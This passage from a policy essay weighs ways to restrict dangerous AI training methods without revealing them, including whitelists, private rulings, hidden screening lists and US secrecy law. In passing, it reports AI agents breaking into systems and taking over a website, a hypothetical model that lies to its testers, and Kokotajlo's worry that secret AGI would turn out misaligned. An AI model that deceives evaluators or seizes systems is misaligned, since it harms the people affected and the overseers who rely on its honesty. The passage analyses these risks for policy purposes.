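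Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state publishes an anonymized summary each year, but so few companies train models of this size that readers may guess which one had the incident. Crowell & Moring notes that Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal would also make developers report "unsafe recursive self-improvement". A rival who obtained such reports would find them even more useful than an agency would.

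The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could reveal more than its audits do. If the Secretary of Commerce publicly suspended one company's project because of an imminent catastrophic risk, every competitor would want to know what the company had found, and some could hire people who had worked there. The order could at least name the data centre that had to stop without naming the experiment.

Complying with these laws mainly involves legal work and meeting deadlines. The university group has almost no revenue and trains no model using close to 10^26 operations, so neither the FRONTIER Act nor the California law would require anything of them. Most of the duties will also still make sense as AI designs change. For example, a company can report a break-in by an AI agent within 15 days whether or not the agent is a transformer. The 10^26 threshold will become outdated, as any threshold does, but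 a California state department recommends updates to the state law's definitions each year.

### Lists of permitted methods

A whitelist is a list of permitted methods, and any other method needs approval. MIRI's draft agreement would use one for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. A whitelist can stop a dangerous method that its drafters have never heard of, and people who read it learn nothing about that method.

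Britain made a similar change to its drug laws. For decades it banned drugs by listing them, and chemists responded by selling slightly different, unlisted substances. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead banned the supply of any psychoactive substance, with exemptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. A government review in 2018 found that open sales in shops had largely ended, though some trade had moved to street dealers. The Act also led to court arguments about what counts as psychoactive, and an AI agency would face similar arguments about whether a small change to an approved method counts as a new method.

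A whitelist can reveal which public methods are dangerous by leaving them out. In the earlier search among 200 research directions, a hobbyist needed 67 tries on average to find one of the two that were dangerous and fruitful. If the agency approves 100 of the harmless directions, he can search the other 100 and needs about 34 tries. If it approves 190, he needs only four, because the ten missing directions are in effect a list of forbidden ones. A whitelist is therefore safest when it leaves out many harmless methods.

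Removing a method from the approved list reveals more than never approving it. If the agency deletes one entry in the middle of the year, readers will see which one and assume that somebody discovered a danger. All approvals could instead expire once a year, and the agency could hide which method is dangerous by also delaying the renewal of 20 harmless ones. People who use the harmless methods would then lack approval until the agency renewed them.

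A refusal also reveals something about whether a method is dangerous. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 applications to use new methods, of which ten are dangerous, and refuses all ten. If it also refuses 297 of the 990 harmless ones, a refused method has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. If it refuses only ten harmless ones, the chance is 50%. The more accurate agency is much fairer to researchers, but each of its refusals reveals more.

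The university group's first test, at 2.4 × 10^21 operations, is too small for MIRI's whitelist to apply, but the larger run is covered. The researchers can see that their method isn't on the list, so they know they need permission, and they have to describe the method to get it. Under MIRI's full agreement, applying could get them into trouble, because it would reveal that they had already done the kind of efficiency research that Article VIII restricts.

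A whitelist goes out of date when someone invents a better method, and stays out of date until the agency reviews that method. If 1% of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 proposed a new way to train models, the agency would have over 200 methods to review from that conference alone.

### Broad categories and private answers

If the agency published its rulings on what *Article VIII* covers, they would gradually turn its broad topics into a specific list. The agency could avoid this by answering each researcher privately.

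Under Article IX of MIRI's draft, every country would have an agency that researchers could ask about the restrictions. The agency would keep track of people working in fields close to the restricted topics and tell them what the restrictions were. It would also penalise violations and provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. Researchers would not have to find the rules for themselves, which would remove much of the unfairness of a rule with a hidden boundary.

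The agency has to decide how much to tell each researcher. Suppose it explains the whole boundary to 5,000 researchers, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it each year. The chance that nobody leaks it in a year is 0.999^5000, or less than 1%. If the agency instead told each researcher only about her own project, there would still be about five leaks a year, but each would reveal only one ruling.

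If the agency privately answered any question, someone could also submit all 200 directions and reconstruct the forbidden list from the replies. To prevent this, the agency would have to identify everyone who asked and refuse hypothetical questions. Honest researchers could then ask only about work they had already planned in some detail, when they might already have written down the dangerous idea.

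For decades the US Internal Revenue Service answered taxpayers' questions in letters that other taxpayers could not read. In 1974 a federal appeals court held that the Freedom of Information Act applied to these letters, and two years later Congress made the agency publish them with names and identifying details removed. Removing those details would not make an AI agency's rulings safe to publish, because the dangerous part is the research method. The agency would need an exemption from disclosure, and a researcher whose project it banned would then be unable to find out whether it had allowed a similar project elsewhere.

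The university group set out to make training cheaper, so they would probably know from the published category that their work was restricted. They would have to ask whether it was banned or only controlled, in which case they could continue under supervision. Even if it was banned, they and anyone they had already told would still know the method.

Categories this broad go out of date slowly, because people will presumably still be trying to make training more efficient in 2036. The private rulings need constant updating, and each change means informing everyone who received the old answer.

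A broad category of efficiency research would restrict mostly harmless work. It could apply to a company that wants its translation model to use less electricity, or to a hospital that can't afford a large model. The agency could give them permission, but they would have to wait for it.

### Hidden lists in DNA screening

Many of the largest companies that make DNA to order belong to a consortium, founded in 2009, whose members check orders against a shared database of sequences from dangerous organisms. Customers can't read the database. If an order matches, an employee reviews it, asks the customer what the DNA is for, and can refuse to fill the order.

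Most of the organisms in the consortium's database come from public control lists, so keeping the database secret does not hide which organisms governments consider dangerous. SecureDNA, a free screening service developed by biologists and cryptographers, goes further by encrypting the comparison so that the service can't read the order and the DNA company can't read the list. Its developers wanted to add newly discovered hazards without announcing them.

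A cloud company could do something similar for AI. Before starting a large training run, it would compare the customer's code with a hidden list of dangerous methods. If the code matched, an official could ask questions before anyone used the chips. Customers would not need to know the list, and most would never learn anything about it.

Training methods are much harder to compare than DNA. A DNA order is a string written in four letters, and a computer can search it for known sequences. Two programmers can write the same training method in code that has hardly a line in common, and a harmless program can look much like a dangerous one. The check would need a person or an AI model with enough knowledge of the forbidden methods to recognise them, and either could leak that knowledge.

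DNA screening also works best when customers have to order from a supplier. The university group owns its eight chips and could finish its first test without asking anybody. If it rented 80 chips for the larger run and the cloud company refused, it would learn that its method was probably on the list. As with private answers, a dishonest customer could submit one method after another to see which raised an alarm, so the service would have to identify its customers and notice anyone whose orders kept matching.

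### The university project under each rule

The table shows how each of the five types of rule, and the hidden list, would deal with the group's discovery if no other rule were in force.

| Rule | What a rule-breaker learns | What happens to the group's method | How the group would know | How the rule ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^25 | Almost nothing, unless officials cut it suddenly | They test and publish it | Multiply parameters by tokens | Badly, unless officials keep lowering it |
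| Ban on superintelligence | Which abilities people fear, but not how to build them | They test and publish it | Obvious for a small model, hard for a large one | Well, apart from vague words such as "easily" |
| Audits and incident reports | Nothing from the law, a little from published documents | They test and publish it | Check the group's computing and revenue | Well |
| Whitelist above 10^22 | Nothing about unknown methods, more about public ones left out | The first test is legal, but the larger run needs permission | See whether the method is listed | Badly, unless the agency reviews new methods quickly |
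| Broad category with private answers | Little, unless rulings leak | The agency supervises or bans it | Ask the agency | Slowly, but rulings need updating |
| Hidden list checked by cloud companies | Little, unless customers can keep testing it | The first test is legal, and the larger run stops only if the method is already listed | Wait for the cloud company's answer | Well if the list stays secret and officials update it |

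The first three rules reveal the least about methods, but none of them would stop the group. That is a serious weakness if a hobbyist could do harm with the method. It matters less if the danger comes from what a large company could do with the method, because the company would still have to train a model, which might be subject to a threshold, an audit or the ban on superintelligence.

Only the broad category covers the first test, and it also covers every other attempt to make training cheaper. If 1,000 university projects a year try to do that and one finds something dangerous, the agency has to supervise or stop 999 harmless projects to catch it. A legislator might accept that if they think the one discovery could lead to human extinction, but would not if they expect the method mainly to reduce electricity bills. A narrower category would exempt most of the 999, but the rule would have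 to describe the method more closely.

A legislature can also combine the rules, as MIRI does. It might require audits of the largest companies, set a compute threshold for licences and use a whitelist for medium-sized runs. The published text would reveal little about dangerous methods, and research like the group's first test would stay legal. The legislature would need to set the threshold low enough to allow for the possibility that somebody discovers and publishes a method that needs little compute.

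Suppose officials are worried about models that now take 10^26 operations to train. If they require a licence at 10^25, the law allows for a tenfold reduction in the computation needed, without naming a method. If efficiency improves threefold each year, that margin lasts about two years. The group's paper would immediately reduce it to a factor of two, which would last less than eight months. A threshold of 10^24 would allow for much more progress, but many smaller developers would then need a licence for models that nobody currently fears.

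## Secret rules and classified research

A government can also deal with the secrecy dilemma by keeping the dangerous research secret, the rule against it secret, or both. The United States has kept research secret under a public rule since 1946. The public can know that hydrogen bomb designs are secret, because knowing that doesn't help anyone build one. A secret rule goes further because the people who have to obey it can't read it.

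### Secret from the moment of creation

Most classified information in the United States is secret because an official decided that releasing it would harm national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this for nuclear weapons by creating a category called Restricted Data. Anything in the category is secret as soon as it exists and stays secret until an official releases it, so lawyers call it "born secret". The category covers making and using atomic weapons, producing the material inside them, and using that material to generate power. Congress added weapon design in 1954.

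Mark and Scher stress that Restricted Data need not belong to the government or come from government research. In theory, a student who worked out a better nuclear bomb on her own would have to keep the idea secret. Passing on Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe the data will be used to do either.

The Act's definition reveals little, because everybody knew after Hiroshima that atomic bombs worked. If Congress wrote a similar definition for "all data on methods that greatly reduce the computation needed to train a frontier model", the university group that cut its training computation to a fifth would have created a secret on the day it got the result. The researchers might need security clearances to discuss it with each other.

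The AI category would also be much harder to keep secret. In 1946 the government already held most of the engineering secrets it wanted to protect, because its own wartime project had produced them. Thousands of papers on efficient AI training have already been published and could not be withdrawn. An AI law would apply to a large share of ordinary AI research, so researchers could produce secret work without intending to, which rarely happens with bomb design.

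### Secrecy orders for inventors

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 imposes secrecy through orders to individual inventors. The patent office shows applications in sensitive fields to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the head of the patent office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. The inventor can appeal within the government and claim compensation. More than 5,000 orders are in force, many on inventions the government paid for.

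Agencies sometimes use this power on academics. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

A secrecy order avoids much of the dilemma because only someone who already knows the idea has to see it. But it does little to stop researchers who publish without applying for a patent, as most AI researchers do. American law also lets inventors apply up to a year after publishing, when an order would be useless. To block publication of the university group's method, Congress would have to require researchers to submit their papers for approval, which the First Amendment makes difficult.

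### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and relied on public sources, tours of weapons factories and interviews with people in the industry. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons but did not stop other countries from getting the bomb.

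The government obtained a draft and sued. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he didn't think it would let a reader build one at home. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, a greater harm than delaying an article.

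In its lawsuit, the government insisted that the article contained Restricted Data, which confirmed that Morland had got the main ideas right. A researcher for the magazine's side also found a report with hydrogen bomb data on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory, where officials had put it by mistake.

In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter from a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, that covered much of the same material. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

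The case therefore did not settle whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The appeals court never ruled on Warren's order, and one district judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. According to Mark and Scher, no other court has directly considered the rule under the First Amendment. They add that the government rarely prosecutes leaks of Restricted Data, partly because a public trial could reveal more secrets. An AI agency would have the same problem, since it might have to explain in court why a training method was dangerous.

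### Which parts of AI work count as speech

The First Amendment protects speech, so a court would first have to decide whether AI research is speech. Mark and Scher think the methods used to train and run a model probably are speech, because people write them in readable programming languages, teach them in university courses and argue about them. They think a model's weights probably aren't, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine instead of communicating with a person. On this view, the university group's paper would have strong protection, while a company's internal code might have less because the company doesn't write it to contribute to a scientific discussion.

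Much of this analysis depends on lawsuits over the 1990s encryption export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence for the program, a set of instructions in English, and his academic paper. They dropped the claim about the paper only after he sued.

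A district court ruled for Bernstein, and a federal appeals panel in the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is expressive when cryptographers use it to explain their ideas, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code also makes a computer do something, but the majority thought it was still protected. Snuffle was a good example for their side because Bernstein had left out a component it needed, so the code explained a method but could not encrypt anything by itself.

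The ruling was narrower than people often suggest. The judges objected to a licensing system that gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no appeal to a court. They did not say that a better system would be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher write that the court denied protection to object code, the translated version of a program that a computer runs, but the court expressly left that question open in a footnote. The question matters for AI because Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code.

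The opinion is no longer a precedent either. In September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case, and its order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed the export rules a few months later, and the case ended without a new decision on whether they were constitutional.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The district court found source code not expressive enough for First Amendment protection, but the Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code, although judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back to decide whether Junger could still challenge the rules, which had changed in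 the meantime. The holding on source code still stands, but it binds courts in only four states. Camp recounts in *Code as Speech* that a third case, brought by the engineer Philip Karn, also went back to a lower court because the rules had changed.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, but the three cases suggest that a rule aimed at published methods is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a rule about chips. The Ninth Circuit panel contrasted the encryption rules with building permits, which generally have little to do with speech, even though a city could misuse them against a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant. A compute threshold resembles a building permit much more than a licence to publish.

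### The test for stopping publication

An order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, classifying a paper does not by itself impose a prior restraint. In 1971 *The New York Times* obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and printed extracts despite the classification. The government had to ask a court for an order to stop it, and the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. If a law classified AI research and a researcher decided to publish anyway, the government would face the same obstacle.

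The test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case. The government must prove that printing the material would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher present this as the rule of the whole Court, but only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion. All nine justices wrote separately, and Justice William Brennan's version was at least as strict. He required a threat comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea.

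The university group's paper would probably fail the test. Publishing it harms nobody directly, because a company would first have to read it, make the method work on a large model and train one, which would take months. The model would then have to do something terrible that its developers failed to prevent. Human extinction would be irreparable, but the government would have trouble showing that the paper would "surely" lead to it.

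The *Progressive* case offers the government some support. Warren thought the danger was immediate enough even though a country that read Morland's article would also have needed years to build a bomb. But nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. They knew of no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are better evidence of danger than anything the government had in 2025, but they came from models inside companies, not from a published paper.

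A licence for releasing models would face an easier test. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from giving legal training to two groups it had designated as terrorists. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. A court might accept similar reasoning if the government refused to let a company publish a model that could help people make biological weapons. The licensing agency would still need clear standards and quick decisions, and a refused company could go to court, where the government would have to justify the refusal.

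The government can also avoid much of the problem by getting people's consent. Its employees and contractors agree to protect secrets before they see them. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without the review he had promised. Congress could make similar promises a condition of grants or access to government data centres. The promises would not bind a hobbyist or a university group that used its own eight chips.

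### Punishing people under a secret rule

A secret list of forbidden methods has another legal problem, because people can't be expected to obey a rule they had no way of knowing. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the philosopher Lon Fuller imagines a king who writes a legal code and keeps it secret. Fuller concludes that the king has not made law at all. His judges can punish people under a code that those people couldn't use to decide what to do.

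American law has a version of this objection. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), a woman had stayed in Los Angeles for more than five days without registering with the police as a convicted felon. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction because she had not known about the duty to register and had no reason to suspect it. A federal statute stops agencies from enforcing rules they should have published in the Federal Register but didn't, except against people who had actual notice of the terms.

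That exception would let an agency tell researchers about a rule privately. In 2002 two airlines refused to let John Gilmore board because he would not show identification or, in one case, submit to a more thorough search. The government would not let him read the order behind the policy. An appeals court ruled against him in 2006, partly because airline staff had told him what he had to do and partly because he faced no criminal penalty. An agency regulating AI could likewise write to a laboratory telling it to stop an experiment. The researchers could be punished for continuing, but not for work they did before the letter arrived.

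Notice is less of a problem under the Atomic Energy Act because the category of restricted information is public and the crime requires a guilty state of mind. An AI law could copy both features. The university group would then be safe if it had no reason to think its method was dangerous, but it could also publish the method before anyone warned it. If the law punished honest mistakes, it would scare researchers away from a large area around the forbidden topic. Bernstein exchanged many letters with officials and still could not find out how a published rule applied to him, so researchers would presumably have even more trouble with a secret one.

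### Fewer people to find mistakes

Outsiders can't point out that a secret list contains harmless methods or leaves out dangerous ones. They also can't challenge a secret interpretation of a law. From 2006, a secret American court accepted the government's view that the Patriot Act allowed it to collect records of nearly all domestic phone calls. Most people learned this from a leak in 2013. Two years later, an ordinary appeals court held that the Act had never allowed the collection.

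Secrecy can make research more dangerous. During the Second World War, workers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee handled uranium without knowing it was for a bomb. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and found that they were planning to store it in amounts that could start a chain reaction. Nobody had told them about the danger, since the explanation would have revealed too much about the weapon. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to advise the plant, and he insisted that its engineers had to know how the material behaved.

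Safety research on AI could be divided in the same way. One cleared team might know how a company trained its model while another studied why the model lied to its testers. If the training method caused the lying, neither team would have enough information to find out. University researchers could contribute nothing to either question.

Daniel Kokotajlo makes a broader case against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for some months because it fears public anger, competitors and a shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy, and the company's leaders and a few officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Officials would hesitate to call in outside experts because any of them might leak information. He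 thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this small group believes is aligned.

He used to hold nearly the opposite view, that openness would intensify the race and that someone who neglected safety or wanted to seize power would win it. He now thinks competitors are already racing about as hard as they can, so announcing a milestone would not speed them up much. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, and notes that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

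Kokotajlo proposes public reports on companies' internal models. He would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers test the models under supervision, which he guesses would put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking them. He does not want companies to publish everything, and would keep the weights away from terrorists.

Kokotajlo's argument is weakest for other American companies, which probably can't spy as well as the Chinese government. They would learn from a high score on a published test that some new approach had worked, and the score would help them persuade investors to pay for a search for it. Researchers who test a model could also reveal how it behaves. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks people exaggerate this drawback. He may be right, because test scores reveal much less than a description of the training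 method. A law could require companies to publish the scores and classify the method, though outside researchers would then have trouble explaining any strange behaviour they found.

### Power and leaks

Officials who can make information secret can also hide their own mistakes. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission directed that documents about experiments on humans be classified if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Doctors had injected plutonium into hospital patients, most of whom did not know what they were getting. An AI agency could similarly classify a report showing that it had approved a dangerous model.

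Companies with clearances would gain power too. They could read research their competitors could not, and would have good reason to stay friendly with the officials who gave them access. The Ninth Circuit panel quoted a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had an incentive not to criticise the encryption rules publicly, because they depended on the officials who granted licences. Kokotajlo fears that if AGI gives its owner great power, even well-meaning people in a secret project would be tempted to use that power to protect themselves, for example from a trial for earlier recklessness.

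Secrets also leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb in 1949 was close to a copy. Mark and Scher cite the case of Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard whom the FBI arrested in 2023 for posting secret documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat room. An AI method could leak as easily, and some people who read it could start using it on their own computers. Under an international agreement, foreign inspectors would need to know some of the secrets to recognise a violation, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

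Even perfect security does not stop other people from having the same idea. Suppose another team would discover a secret method after one year on average, and that it would leak after four years on average. If neither event becomes more or less likely over time, the secret lasts for an average of

1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8 years

Preventing every leak would extend this to one year, a gain of about ten weeks. If rediscovery took ten years on average, the secret would last about 2.9 years with the leaks and ten without them. Strict security is therefore worth much more for a hard engineering secret than for an AI method that several companies are about to find.

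### Whether secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

Defenders of classification can point out that, more than 80 years after Hiroshima, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher note that nobody has used one in war since 1945, and that there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group having one. They suggest that secrecy may be part of the reason.

The main alternative explanation is that bomb material is scarce. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually takes a large industrial plant. Muth, in *Open-Source Nukes* (2025), argues that guarding this material is the best protection and that trying to keep 80-year-old designs secret is futile. He would even publish tested designs for small bombs, because he thinks secrecy drives countries to run dangerous experiments near their own people. He acknowledges that this is a minority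 view.

An American experiment partly supports him. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory hired young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design an atomic bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years. They did not have to obtain any plutonium, which would have been much harder.

Hydrogen bombs are better evidence that secrecy delays other countries. American scientists found the crucial design idea in 1951. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the same idea in 1955, Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. France had tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and had plenty of good physicists, so its eight-year wait was at least partly due to not having the idea. But the Soviet Union and Britain, which had the most experience, were delayed much less.

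The two explanations are hard to separate because secrecy helps keep the material scarce. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from a company in the Netherlands where he had worked. Pakistan used them to make material for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These countries would have had more trouble enriching uranium if the designs had stayed secret.

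AI chips and training methods are connected in the same way. If a secret method that cuts computation tenfold leaked, it would have the same effect as giving everyone ten times as many chips. Secrecy could therefore make a limit on chips last longer, but only until someone else found the method. The nuclear record gives little reason to think that secrecy would work without the limit on chips.

### Secrecy without a law

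AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the computing power used and the training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some important papers for six months. Around the same time, Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announce a frontier capability three to nine months after developing it.

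A company can silence people more easily than the government can. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a company can require employees to sign confidentiality agreements and sue them for breaches. Until 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose their shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the departing employees, refused, and the company dropped the policy after it became public.

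If officials learn that a company has found a dangerous method, they may have little need for a public ban. They could privately order the company not to use the method, which the company would already have reasons to keep secret. The order would give the company adequate notice and reveal the danger only to people who already knew the method. A court would also be more likely to accept it than an order against publishing, because it would restrict training rather than speech. But the public would not know about the order, so it could not tell whether officials had enforced it fairly or exempted a company they liked.

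Company secrecy has most of the drawbacks of classification, but it isn't aimed at dangerous research. For example, OpenAI could have disclosed its agents' takeover of the German website weeks earlier without teaching anyone a training method. Companies also publish dangerous methods when they expect to benefit. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason, and developers around the world soon copied the method.
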